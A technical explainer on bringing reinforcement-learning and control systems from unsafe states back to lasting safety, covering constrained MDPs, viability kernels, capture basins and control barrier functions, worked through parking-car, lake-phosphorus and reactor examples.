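# Bringing an unsafe learning system to safe behavior without assuming a safe start

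## Safe sets, policies and the assumption of a safe start

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, such as a minimum distance from obstacles or a limit on expected damage. Control theory, the engineering discipline used to keep aircraft level and reactors at the right temperature, has worked on such constraints for much longer. In both fields, most methods that come with a proof of safety assume that the system starts out safe and prove that it stays safe. Such a proof does not help in the harder case, where the system is currently unsafe or has not been shown to be safe.

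### States, actions and policies

A car that parks itself in a garage illustrates the basic terms. Its state is its distance from the back wall and its speed. Every second, the software picks an action: roll forward half a meter, hold still, or roll back half a meter. The dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and action into the next state, perhaps with some randomness, since tires slip on a wet floor. The policy is the rule the software uses to pick actions. In a learning system, it is usually a neural network whose numerical parameters change during training. The owner wants a meter of free space in front of the wall so that people can walk past, and this requirement is the constraint. The safe set contains all states that satisfy the constraint, here those with the car at least a meter from the wall.

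The safe set contains every state that satisfies the constraints now, regardless of what happens next. A car two meters from a wall is in the safe set even if it is heading for the wall at 50 kilometers an hour and can't brake in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set from the set of states from which a given policy keeps satisfying the constraints. Control theorists use a more permissive test to define the viability kernel, which contains every state from which at least one choice of actions would keep the system safe forever.

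To turn such a situation into a learning problem, researchers mostly use the constrained Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice with a reward to maximize and one or more expected costs to keep under limits. ("Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.) In the version that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use, the ingredients are a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$, a distribution from which the starting state comes, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less. The learner looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

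$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The expectation averages over starting states, the policy's random choices and the noise in the dynamics. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most the safety budget $d$. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same model with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The framework has uses well beyond vehicles, and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) lists fine-tuning language models for harmlessness as one of them.

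### Unsafe states and unsafe policies

The word "safe" can describe either states or policies. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, divide states into safe and unsafe regions by the sign of a function $g$. For the garage, $g$ would be the distance to the wall minus one meter. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy safe if it satisfies the limit on cumulative cost. These two definitions can disagree, as simple arithmetic shows.

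Suppose the car incurs a cost of 1 for each second it spends within one meter of the wall, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 2. If it starts three meters from the wall and its policy is to creep forward and stop at half a meter, it incurs no cost for the first four seconds and 1 per second from the fifth second on. The discounted total is $0.9^5/(1-0.9)\approx 5.9$, so the policy is far over budget even though the starting state is safe. If the car instead starts half a meter from the wall and its policy is to back away, it incurs a cost of 1 immediately and nothing more once it reaches the one-meter line a second later. This policy is feasible despite the unsafe starting state, because its total cost is only half the budget.

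Feasibility also depends on an average, so a feasible policy can still behave badly in some runs. A policy that parks correctly three times in four and stops at half a meter the fourth time has an expected cost of about 1.5, which is within the budget, although one car in four blocks the passage. If that car hit the wall instead, and the cost function assigned the same 1 per second, the policy would still be within the budget. Recovery problems therefore often need a hard limit as well, a second and looser constraint (never touch the wall) that must hold in every run, even while the ordinary constraint is broken.

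Several authors object mainly to constraints that hold only on average. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that methods built on expected costs or bounded violation probabilities still let the learner visit unsafe states during training. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) impose the constraint on every state the system enters. They argue that a guarantee in expectation is too weak when a single violation can cause the damage, as with a rover on Mars.

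Methods also differ in when the constraint must hold. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* distinguishes safe exploration, in which every policy during training must satisfy the constraints, from safe convergence, in which only the final policy must. Safe convergence methods can guarantee a feasible policy at the end of training without limiting how many infeasible policies the system runs before then. The assumption of a safe start belongs mainly to safe exploration.

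### What the proofs take for granted

The assumption comes in several forms, and the proofs lean on it in different places.

Murali and colleagues assume a safe start because their safety proof needs a base case. Without that assumption, the rover does not know which terrain is safe, so at time zero it "cannot certify any state as safe", and its first move could be unsafe. They therefore assume an initial set of states $S_0$ whose safety is known. They also assume that the safety value $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If a certified place has a safety value of at least $l$, then a place at distance $D$ from it has a safety value of at least $l - LD$. The rover may add the new place to its map if this bound clears the threshold and the rover can get there and back. The proof is by induction. Because $S_0$ is safe and each enlargement of a safe map is safe, the rover stays safe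 throughout with high probability. In a simulation on real Martian terrain, one sixth of which was too steep, the algorithm committed no safety violations.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues do the same with controls, which serve as policies, for systems subject to continuous random disturbance. They assume there is at least one pair of a control and a time at which the system is in the safe region with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The first experiment uses such a pair, and its data allow the algorithm to certify neighboring controls. They write that "without such a point, safe learning cannot be initiated".

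Wendl and colleagues assume a safe start in the form of a conservative prior policy, obtained from a simulator or old data, that satisfies the cost limit under every model of the dynamics they consider plausible. The learner then tries more ambitious policies. Before each action, the algorithm adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the system takes that action and then switches to the prior policy. The ambitious policy acts until the sum reaches $d$, when the prior policy takes over. The safety theorem holds because the system can always finish the episode within the cost limit by switching to the prior policy. If the prior policy itself exceeded the limit, it would take over at the start and the limit would still be violated.

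Interior-point methods use the assumption in their very formula. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, write $V_i(\theta)$ for the margin by which the policy with parameters $\theta$ satisfies constraint $i$, and $V_0(\theta)$ for its expected reward. They then climb the function

$$B_\eta(\theta)=V_0(\theta)+\eta\sum_i \log V_i(\theta),\qquad \eta>0 .$$

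As a margin shrinks toward zero, its logarithm falls toward minus infinity, so the updates steer away from the boundary. The proof requires a known starting point $\theta_0$ at which every margin is at least some positive number, and a condition that guarantees a way back inward from any point near the boundary. Under these assumptions, all later policies also keep a positive margin with high probability. For accuracy $\varepsilon$, the method needs roughly $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times as many samples as the best comparable method needs to satisfy the constraints only on average.

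At an infeasible start, at least one constraint value $V_i$ is negative, so its logarithm is undefined. If the gradient formula were applied anyway, that constraint's term, $\eta\,\nabla V_i/V_i$, would change sign and push the parameters toward a larger violation instead of away from the boundary. Making an infeasible policy feasible therefore takes other update rules. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their goal rules out such a start. Their definition of safe exploration includes the first policy, so an algorithm that starts with an infeasible one cannot satisfy it, whatever it does afterward.

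The remaining variants are more technical, but they still matter. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy keeps its cost below $d$ by some fixed margin under every dynamics model compatible with their prior knowledge. This guarantees at least one candidate safe policy in each episode, so the algorithm runs out of options only when it has nothing more to explore. Without prior knowledge, they say, safety is "generally ill-posed". Chow and colleagues start from a feasible baseline policy and use its expected remaining cost in each state to construct an upper bound that later policies must respect. They introduce the baseline "without loss of generality" and suggest in a footnote that one could take the policy that minimizes the constraint cost. That policy can be calculated if the model of the environment is known, but otherwise somebody has to find it by experiment, and the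 experiments may be the same unsafe runs that the baseline was meant to prevent.

Many papers assume some form of safe start. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes a similar assumption about the initial state and compares it to the initial safe seed in four earlier works on safe exploration and to the safe terminal sets in four others on model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. Ni and Kamgarpour call their own version common in the analysis of constrained Markov decision processes. Lim and colleagues, whose learner gathers experience with a policy that stays inside the safe set, acknowledge that obtaining such a policy "may be trivial in some environments but challenging in others".

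A safe start also limits what the learner can find afterward. The policies that satisfy a constraint may form several disconnected sets, and Vignola and colleagues guarantee a near-optimal result only within the set or sets connected to the starting set. A learner that never leaves the safe region also learns little about the area outside it, which is what a system that starts there needs to know about. Brogat-Motte and colleagues measured the effect of staying safe on a simulated two-dimensional system. When they held the tolerated failure probability to 0.1, the mean squared error of the learned safety predictions was 0.70, on a quantity that runs from 0 to 1. When they removed the safety and reset thresholds, the error was 0.0023. They attribute the difference to how much of the range of controls the learner had tried.

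### When there is no safe start

Brogat-Motte and colleagues reasonably defend the assumption of a safe start on the grounds that robots and industrial processes usually begin in safe conditions. At time zero no control has had any effect yet, so every control is safe at that moment if the initial state is safe. A car parked in the street outside the garage is in no one's way, so an engineer who can always leave it there already has a feasible policy. This defense holds as long as inaction is safe, the system is at rest, and the constraint is the one the engineer had in mind, but any of these conditions can fail.

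A new policy is the clearest example of an unsafe start. A neural network with random parameters has no tendency toward caution and may well output "roll forward" at every distance from the wall. The learner has to start with this policy if there is no simulator or record of safe driving to build a better one from.

A safe policy can also become unsafe when the environment changes. For example, a policy that stops the car exactly one meter from the wall has a cost of zero, but if the floor is wet and the car slides another half meter, the same policy has a cost of 5.9. Wendl and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem on five simulated tasks by training the prior policies under one set of dynamics and then continuing to learn under another. Their algorithm stayed within the cost limit on all five. This is good evidence that a safe start can survive a change, but the researchers had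 made the prior policies pessimistic in anticipation of a mismatch. The proof covers only dynamics within the range that the designers defined as plausible in advance.

Constraints can also change after a system is in service. Suppose the owner buys a wheelchair and now needs a meter and a half of space. The cost of the policy that stops at one meter rises from zero to about 6.6, and a car already parked there is now in an unsafe state, although neither the car nor its software has changed. Any new regulation or newly recognized hazard can have the same effect.

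Faults discovered after release are another case, because the policy was never feasible. If the distance sensor reads half a meter too long, the car has been stopping too close since the first day, though its makers believed otherwise. The theorems require a start that is safe and that the designer knows to be safe. A late discovery shows that the designer never had this knowledge, and it may also cast doubt on the backup policy if that policy relies on the same sensor.

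In all these situations, a guarantee has to cover more than whether the system stays safe once it reaches safety. It also has to cover whether the system can get there from its current state, given its dynamics and any hard limit, and what harm it does first. That harm might be counted in seconds inside the forbidden meter or in bad parkings during retraining. Improving one of these can make another worse. For example, a car that reverses at full speed leaves the forbidden meter soonest, but it may hit someone standing behind it.

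## Which unsafe starting points can be brought to lasting safety

The size of a violation is a poor predictor of whether a system can recover from it. Suppose a car must stay at least 5 meters from a wall (the safe set), must never hit it (the hard limit), and can accelerate at up to 6 m/s² in either direction. At a closing speed of $v$, it needs $v^2/(2\times 6)=v^2/12$ meters to stop. If it is 4 meters from the wall and closing at 6 m/s, it needs 3 meters, so it can stop 1 meter short of the wall and back out to the 5-meter line. If it is closing at 8 m/s from the same distance, it needs 5.33 meters and hits the wall at 4 m/s under full braking. The car starts 1 meter too close to the wall in both cases, so a sensor that measured only distance would show the same violation.

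Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory, which sorts states by what the system can still do from them. Its two main sets are the viability kernel and the capture basin.

### The two sets and the four kinds of state

Let $x$ be the state, $u$ the action and $\dot x=f(x,u)$ the dynamics, so that $f$ gives the direction and speed at which the state moves. A starting state $x_0$ and a choice of action at every later moment, $u(\cdot)$, together determine one trajectory $x_u(t)$. With $K$ for the safe set, Bayen and Rapaport (2017), in *About the Minimal Time Crisis Problem*, define the viability kernel as

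$$\mathrm{Viab}(K)=\{x_0\in K:\ \text{there is a } u(\cdot) \text{ such that } x_u(t)\in K \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}.$$

Since such a choice only has to exist, a car in the kernel can still crash if its policy never brakes.

The capture basin needs a target set $Z$ and a set $H$ of permitted states on the way there. In the version that Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, use, it is

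$$\mathrm{Capt}^{H}(Z)=\{x_0:\ \text{there are } u(\cdot) \text{ and a finite } T \text{ with } x_u(T)\in Z \text{ and } x_u(t)\in H \text{ for all } t<T\}.$$

The time $T$ can be arbitrarily long, so a recovery that takes a century counts as much as one that takes a second.

For a recovery problem, the target is the kernel, $Z=\mathrm{Viab}(K)$, and $H$ contains the states that respect the hard limit. $H$ has to be larger than $K$ because a recovery path starts outside $K$. If $H$ were equal to $K$, every unsafe state would be outside $H$ at time zero, and the capture basin would shrink to the kernel. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, define the capture basin for a target inside $K$ and paths that stay in $K$. Their definition suits a system that starts safe and has to reach a target, but it can't describe a return to $K$ from outside.

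The kernel and the basin divide all states into four kinds. The right-hand column gives the condition for the car at distance $d$ closing at speed $v$.

| Kind of state | Where it lies | The car |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and able to stay so | in $\mathrm{Viab}(K)$ | $d\ge 5+v^2/12$ |
| Safe now but bound to fail | in $K$, outside $\mathrm{Viab}(K)$ | $5\le d<5+v^2/12$ |
| Unsafe but recoverable | outside $K$, in $\mathrm{Capt}^H(\mathrm{Viab}(K))$ | $v^2/12<d<5$ |
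| Unsafe and beyond recovery | outside $K$ and outside the capture basin | $d<5$ and $d\le v^2/12$ |

Some states that are safe now but bound to fail can be brought back to safety, and others cannot. A car 6 meters from the wall and closing at 6 m/s stops 3 meters from it, then returns. A car at the same distance closing at 9 m/s needs 6.75 meters to stop, so it will hit the wall, although it has not yet broken any rule. It is in a worse position than a car 4 meters out and closing at 6 m/s, which is already in violation but can still stop in time. An alarm set at the 5-meter line would sound immediately for the car that can stop in time, but not at first for the one that will crash.

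### The choice of hard limit

Suppose somebody leaves a row of bicycles against the wall, so the car must now stay at least 2 meters from the wall. From 4 meters out, the car has 2 meters in which to stop, so it can recover only from closing speeds of up to $\sqrt{12\times 2}\approx 4.9$ m/s, whereas with the bare wall as the limit it could recover from anything below 6.9 m/s. The car closing at 6 m/s can therefore no longer recover, even though its position, its brakes and the 5-meter rule are unchanged. If the wall were only a chalk line and there were no hard limit, the car could recover from any speed.

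"Recoverable" thus means recoverable under a particular hard limit, and whoever sets that limit decides which harms count as final. A tighter limit rules out more damage during recovery, but it can only shrink the set of recoverable states. Sorting states by recoverability also gives no guidance on what to do in an unrecoverable one. The car closing at 6 m/s will reach the bicycles whatever it does, but it should still brake. Comparing the remaining bad outcomes requires a measure of harm.

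### Why the target is the kernel

A simpler goal would be to get the system back into the safe set by any route, but the system may not be able to stay there. With a single wall, reaching the safe set is enough, because a car that crosses the 5-meter line outward is moving away from the wall and can keep its distance from then on. With a second wall 12 meters from the first and the same 5-meter rule, the safe set is a strip 2 meters wide. A car that starts 1 meter from the first wall and accelerates away at full power reaches the strip at 6.9 m/s and needs 4 meters to stop. It crosses the strip in a third of a second and stops 3 meters from the second wall, violating the rule again. If it instead accelerates for 2.5 meters and brakes for 2.5, it enters the strip slowly enough to stop in the middle and stay there.

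Kittel and colleagues name three kinds of region from which a system can never reach lasting safety. From "eddies" it can return to the safe set $K$ again and again, from "abysses" only a finite number of times, and from "trenches" never. Bayen and Rapaport express the difference between entering $K$ and staying there as an inequality: the least total time a system must spend outside $K$ (the time of crisis) is never more than the least time it needs to reach $\mathrm{Viab}(K)$. It can be less, because a trajectory may pass through $K$ before it reaches a state from which it can remain there.

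A controller that aims only to end the present violation may cause a different one. Kittel and colleagues illustrate their method with a small model of the climate and the world economy. They require at most 345 billion tonnes of atmospheric carbon above the preindustrial level and economic output of at least 40 trillion dollars a year. Without intervention, the model has a resting point at 350 billion tonnes, slightly over the limit. Halving the basic growth rate moves that resting point to 175 billion tonnes, but output there is only 24 trillion dollars, far below the required minimum. They found no growth rate that brings this resting point within both limits.

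A system brought back to the kernel may need effort forever to stay there. Kittel and colleagues therefore distinguish "shelters", the states from which the system stays safe under its default dynamics, without intervention. A car parked 6 meters from the wall on level ground is in a shelter. If the ground slopes down to the wall, the same car is in the kernel only as long as the brake works. In some systems, the only way to reach a shelter from a kernel state outside it is through unsafe states. The operator then has to choose between staying safe throughout, which takes constant effort, and accepting a temporary violation to reach a state that stays safe without effort.

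### A lake that stays damaged after the cause is gone

In the car example, the wall makes some states irrecoverable. A system can also be beyond recovery with no wall anywhere, because the damaged state sustains itself. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, worked this out for lakes that turn from clear to murky when too much phosphorus washes in from farmland. With $P$ for the phosphorus in the water and $L$ for the yearly input from human activity, the model is

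$$\frac{dP}{dt}=-bP+L+r\,\frac{P^q}{m^q+P^q}.$$

The lake loses a proportion $b$ of its phosphorus each year. The last term is recycling, the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. Recycling reaches half its maximum rate $r$ when $P=m$. Martin uses $q=8$ and $r=m=1$. The high exponent makes recycling rise sharply, from about 0.004 units a year at $P=0.5$ to 0.5 at $P=1$.

The value of $b$ decides what happens when somebody raises the inputs and later lowers them again.

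- At $b=2$ the lake is reversible. It sheds phosphorus so quickly that the level in the water follows the inputs up and back down.
- At $b=0.8$ the lake is hysteretic, which means that its present condition depends on its history as well as on its present inputs. As $L$ creeps upward, $P$ rises gently until $L$ reaches about 0.51, and then jumps from about 0.74 to nearly 1.9. Returning $L$ to 0.5 does not bring the clear water back. $L$ has to fall below about 0.14 before the lake clears.
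- At $b=0.4$ the lake is irreversible. The jump comes earlier, at an input of about 0.23, and undoing it would take an input of about −0.38. Inputs can't be negative, so no cut in farm runoff is deep enough.

Returning the farms' phosphorus input to its earlier level doesn't restore the lake, because after the jump the lake has a second source of phosphorus that does not depend on the farms. At $b=0.8$ and an input of 0.3, the model has two stable phosphorus levels, a clear one near 0.38 and a murky one near 1.6. In the murky lake, the sediment supplies almost a full unit a year, three times as much as the farms do. Someone who knows only the current input can't tell whether the lake is clear or murky. The irreversibility at $b=0.4$ also depends on the available actions. Martin's manager can change only the inputs, while a manager who could remove phosphorus from the water directly would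 have a larger capture basin.

Martin's safe set requires phosphorus in the water to be at most 0.5 and the input to stay between 0.1, below which farming loses money, and 1. The manager can change the input by at most 0.1 a year, since farms and laws adapt slowly. These rules give the kernel a curved edge, along which cutting inputs at full speed only just keeps the water clear. If the manager could cut faster, the kernel would be larger. Some lakes beyond the edge are clear today but certain to turn murky. For example, a lake with $P=0.45$ and $L=0.8$ passes the phosphorus limit within two months, whereas cutting the input to 0.1 takes seven years. Two lakes can have these same measurements and clear water but different outcomes, depending on $b$. If $b=0.8$, the lake turns murky but later clears, because an input of 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.14. If $b=0.4$, it never clears.

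The hard limit matters here as much as it did for the car. In one of Martin's two versions, the farmers refuse any loss, so the input may never drop below 0.1, and the best the manager can do is cut to 0.1 at full speed and hold it there. In the other, losses are allowed but count toward the cost of restoration, and the best course is to cut below the farmers' minimum for a while and then return to it. For some lakes, this difference decides whether they recover. Take the irreversible lake with $P=0.9$ and $L=0.1$. If the input has to stay at 0.1, the lake gains 0.40 units of phosphorus a year and loses 0.36, so the phosphorus keeps climbing until the damage is permanent. If the manager may cut the input to zero over the next year, the phosphorus peaks at about 0.91 and then falls, and the farmers can go back to 0.1 once the water is clear. The manager has little time to decide, because once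 phosphorus rises above roughly 0.94, even an input of zero cannot save the lake.

The kernel can also be empty. Suppose farmers around the irreversible lake need an input of 0.3. No steady phosphorus level below 0.5 is compatible with that input, so the two rules can't both hold permanently from any starting point. The manager could still cut the input, wait for the phosphorus to drop, allow 0.3 for about a year, and cut again before the lake tips. Farmers and swimmers would then both be satisfied for part of each cycle, which makes this an eddy in the sense of Kittel and colleagues. Lasting safety would require relaxing a constraint or finding a new kind of action, because better control can't achieve it.

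### Computing the kernel and the basin

For the car, a formula gives the kernel directly. For most systems no formula exists, and a computer has to find the set by elimination. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, describe the procedure for systems that move in discrete steps, $x(t+1)=f(x(t),u(t))$. It begins with the whole safe set, $V_0=K$, and in each round keeps only the states from which some action leads to a state that survived the previous round:

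$$V_{k+1}=\{x\in V_k:\ \text{there is an action } u \text{ with } f(x,u)\in V_k\}.$$

For example, suppose the car chooses an action once a second and its closing speed is 0, 6, 12 or 18 m/s. One second of full braking from v m/s reduces the speed by 6 m/s and moves the car forward v − 3 meters. The entries below are the smallest distances, in meters, that remain after each round.

| Closing speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
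|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 m/s | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 m/s | 5 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 18 m/s | 5 | 20 | 29 | 32 |

The first round keeps the state at 16 meters and 12 m/s, because a second of braking takes the car to 7 meters and 6 m/s, which is still in the safe set. But the same round deletes the state at 7 meters and 6 m/s, because a car there cannot stop before reaching 4 meters. The second round then deletes the state at 16 meters and 12 m/s, because the car can no longer get from there to any state left in the set. Each round extends the check by one second. A fourth round would delete nothing, and Ocaña Anaya and colleagues show that if a round leaves the set unchanged, that set is the kernel. The last column agrees with the formula $5+v^2/12$.

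The number of rounds depends on how far in the future a safety violation can occur. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues prove that one round is enough for a class of two-species fisheries in which each species has a minimum stock and a minimum catch. The result requires that neither stock shrinks when both stocks and both catches are at their minimums. They apply it to hake and anchovy off Peru.

The capture basin grows in the opposite direction. The computer starts with the target and, in each round, adds every permitted state from which some action leads into the current set. For the car, the first round adds the state at 4 meters, moving away at 6 m/s. The second adds standing still at 1 meter, and the third adds the state that recovers, at 4 meters and closing at 6 m/s. The state at 4 meters, closing at 12 m/s, is never added because the car hits the wall whatever action it takes.

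Systems that move continuously need one more device, which the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre supplied in 1994. As Kittel and colleagues describe the Saint-Pierre algorithm, it lays a grid over the state space with spacing $h$ and picks a short time step $\Delta t$. For each grid point $x$ and each action $u$, it computes where a straight-line move would end, $x+f(x,u)\Delta t$. That spot will rarely be a grid point, so the algorithm counts as successors all grid points within a distance of

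$$h+\tfrac{1}{2}Ml\,(\Delta t)^2 .$$

The first term accounts for the gaps between grid points, and the second for the error of treating a curved path as straight. Here $M$ bounds the speed of motion and $l$ bounds how sharply $f$ changes from place to place. The elimination then runs as before, and a grid point survives a round if at least one action has a surviving successor.

Saint-Pierre proved that the result converges to the true kernel as $h$ and $\Delta t$ shrink together in the right way. At any finite resolution, though, the generous radius lets in states outside the kernel, so a system near the computed edge may be bound to fail even though the map shows it as safe. The radius can also make a lost state look recoverable. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues point to an approximation from the inside, using viability domains. A viability domain is a set in which every state has an acceptable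 action that keeps the system in the set. Every such set lies within the kernel, so an engineer who finds one can rely on it without knowing how much of the kernel it misses.

The harder problem is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a model with two variables has 10,000 states and one with three has a million. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and so $10^{24}$ states. Rougé (2013), in *Resilience and vulnerability in the framework of viability theory*, writes that only models with very few degrees of freedom are tractable in practice. *Lake eutrophication*, a follow-up to Martin's study, adds phosphorus in the sediment as a third variable and represents the edge of the kernel with support vector machines, a method of learning a boundary from labeled examples.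 In some regions the slow change of the sediment altered the answer, and the results were sensitive to uncertainty in parameters that the smaller model leaves out. The kernel's accuracy depends on the model, and the grid method pushes modelers toward small models that may omit such variables. Later researchers have trained neural networks to estimate these sets for larger systems, but their estimates lack the convergence proof.

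### Systems with random disturbances

With random dynamics, almost no starting state guarantees safety forever. A run of wet years could wash enough phosphorus into almost any lake to make it unsafe. Rougé therefore replaces certainty with a probability $\beta$ and "forever" with a long period $\tau$. The stochastic viability kernel $\mathrm{Viab}(\beta,\tau)$ contains the states from which some strategy keeps the system in $K$ for the whole period with probability at least $\beta$. Rougé calls these states robust. For example, $\mathrm{Viab}(0.99,100)$ contains the states from which some strategy gives at least a 99% chance of staying safe for 100 steps.

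Recovery then means reaching a robust state by a deadline $T$ much shorter than $\tau$, and the quantity of interest is the highest probability of doing so under any strategy. Dynamic programming, which works backward from the deadline, computes it. Let $V(t,x)$ be the best chance of recovery from state $x$ with $t$ steps left. If $x$ is robust, $V(t,x)=1$. If $x$ is not robust and no time is left, $V(0,x)=0$. In all other cases

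$$V(t,x)=\max_{u}\sum_{y}\Pr(y\mid x,u)\,V(t-1,y),$$

where $y$ runs over the possible next states. The boundary between recoverable and lost states becomes a gradient, and a state can have, say, a 70% chance of recovery within 30 steps.

The best strategy for bringing a system to safety can depend on the deadline. Suppose an overheating reactor allows two responses. An emergency flush restores it to a robust state within the hour with probability 0.7 and otherwise ruins it. Slow cooling succeeds in any given hour with probability 0.4 and otherwise changes nothing. With one hour left, the flush is better, at 0.7 against 0.4. With two hours left, the operators should cool first and flush only if that fails, for a total chance of $0.4+0.6\times 0.7=0.82$. With three hours left, cooling for up to two hours before flushing raises the chance to 0.89. The two-hour plan has only a 0.4 chance of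 succeeding within the first hour, compared with 0.7 for an immediate flush. Rougé notes more generally that the best strategy for one deadline is usually not the best for a shorter one.

The example also shows a weakness in the criterion. A reactor that is still hot but recoverable at the deadline scores zero, the same as a ruined one, so the gamble scores better in the final hour. Operators who cooled for both hours would have a 0.64 chance of success and no chance of ruin, and many people would prefer that to a 0.82 chance of success and a 0.18 chance of ruin. For a system that can suffer permanent damage, the measure should either set a distant deadline or give some credit to states that are still recoverable when time runs out.

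The choice of $\beta$ and $\tau$ also involves a trade-off. Stricter values shrink the robust set, so the system needs longer to reach it but is more secure once there. Reaching the set guarantees less than it does without randomness, because chance can carry the system back out while it is still within $K$. Rougé notes that the actions that best keep the system in $K$ may then differ from those that best return it to a robust state, so the operator may have to choose between them.

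All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. Rougé's method requires disturbances that are independent from one step to the next and always follow the same known distribution. It leaves rare large shocks out of the calculation, which starts from the state the system is in after such a shock. Mathias, Deffuant and Brias (2024), in *From tipping point to tipping set*, observe that a system under constant smaller random disturbances can move back and forth between a good regime and a bad one instead of tipping once, so a single threshold no longer separates the lakes that will stay clear from those that will not.

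## Barrier functions when the constraint is already violated

Computing a viability kernel becomes impractical once a system has more than a few variables. Engineers often avoid this by looking for a barrier function, a single function of the state whose behavior rules out an accident. They usually use it to prove that a safe system stays safe, but newer versions can also bring an unsafe system back to safety by a deadline if its actions are strong enough.

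### Why a barrier certificate needs a safe start

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, consider a system with a fixed policy, whose motion $\dot x=f(x,d)$ depends only on its state $x$ and on disturbances $d$. They want to prove that no trajectory from a set of starting states $X_0$ reaches a set of unsafe states $X_u$. Their proof is a barrier certificate, a differentiable function $B$ with three properties:

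$$B(x)>0 \text{ on } X_u,\qquad B(x)\le 0 \text{ on } X_0,\qquad \frac{\partial B}{\partial x}f(x,d)\le 0 \text{ wherever } B(x)=0.$$

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. $B$ starts at or below zero and can't rise through zero, so the system never reaches a state where $B$ is positive. Since $B$ is positive in every unsafe state, checking the conditions proves safety without computing any trajectories.

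Read literally, the third condition allows $B$ to pass from negative to positive. For example, if $x$ moves along a line at a speed of 1 and $B(x)=x^3$, the rate of change of $B$ is zero at $x=0$, yet $B$ becomes positive immediately afterward. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace results of this type to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s, and they point out that the theorem also requires a nonzero gradient on the boundary. Prajna and Jadbabaie also have a stricter version that prevents this crossing by not allowing $B$ to rise anywhere.

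For the car that closes on a wall at speed $v$ from distance $d$ with its brakes fully on, one certificate is $B=5+v^2/12-d$. The car's stopping distance, $v^2/12$, shrinks as fast as its distance to the wall, so $B$ stays constant until the car stops. Every state closer than 5 meters has a positive $B$. The certificate therefore covers all starts with $d\ge 5+v^2/12$, which is the car's whole viability kernel.

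Suppose that $X_0$ also contains the car at 4 meters from the wall, closing at 6 m/s. $B$ must be at most zero at this state because it is in $X_0$, and positive because it is also in $X_u$, so no barrier function exists. One state shared by the two sets is enough to cause this contradiction. If a barrier function did exist, the theorem would falsely prove that the system never enters an unsafe state, even though it can start in one. But this car can stop a meter short of the wall and back out, so the lack of a certificate is no evidence about whether it can recover.

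A proof of recovery must also show that the system reaches the safe set in finite time, without breaking the hard limit on the way, and then stays there. Staying there is ordinary forward invariance, but reaching the set is a different kind of claim. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, a Caltech thesis, combines barrier certificates with density functions to prove both that a system reaches a set and that it avoids one.

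### The control barrier condition below zero

A certificate checks a policy that somebody has already chosen. A control barrier function helps to choose the actions. Ames and colleagues work with systems of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, in which the action $u$ enters linearly, and with a function $h$ that is at least zero exactly on the safe set. They require that at every state in the region of interest some permitted action achieves

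$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h)=kh$ with a positive constant $k$. With $k=0.5$, $h$ may fall by up to 1 per second when it stands at 2, by up to 0.1 per second when it stands at 0.2, and not at all when it reaches zero. The system may approach the boundary of the safe set, but more and more slowly.

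The condition works as a filter on an ordinary controller. At each moment, a computer replaces the controller's proposed action with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. Because the rate of change of $h$ depends linearly on the action, finding that action is a small quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve in milliseconds.

Earlier control barrier functions grew to infinity at the boundary of the safe set, like the logarithms in interior-point methods, and were undefined outside it. The newer $h$ is defined on both sides. When $h$ is negative, $-\alpha(h)$ is positive, so the same inequality forces $h$ to rise. Ames and colleagues prove that controllers satisfying this inequality draw the system back toward the safe set, and they present this as protection against noise and modeling errors that push a safe system out.

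The pull weakens as the system gets closer, however. Let $w=-h$ be the size of the violation. With $\alpha(h)=kh$, the condition becomes $dw/dt\le-kw$, and therefore

$$w(t)\le w(0)\,e^{-kt}.$$

The lower bound $h(0)e^{-kt}$ approaches zero but never reaches it. With $h(0)=-2$ and $k=0.5$, the condition guarantees $h\ge-0.27$ after 4 seconds and $h\ge-0.013$ after 10 seconds. A controller that does more than the condition requires may cross into the safe set, but a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible will often do only what is required.

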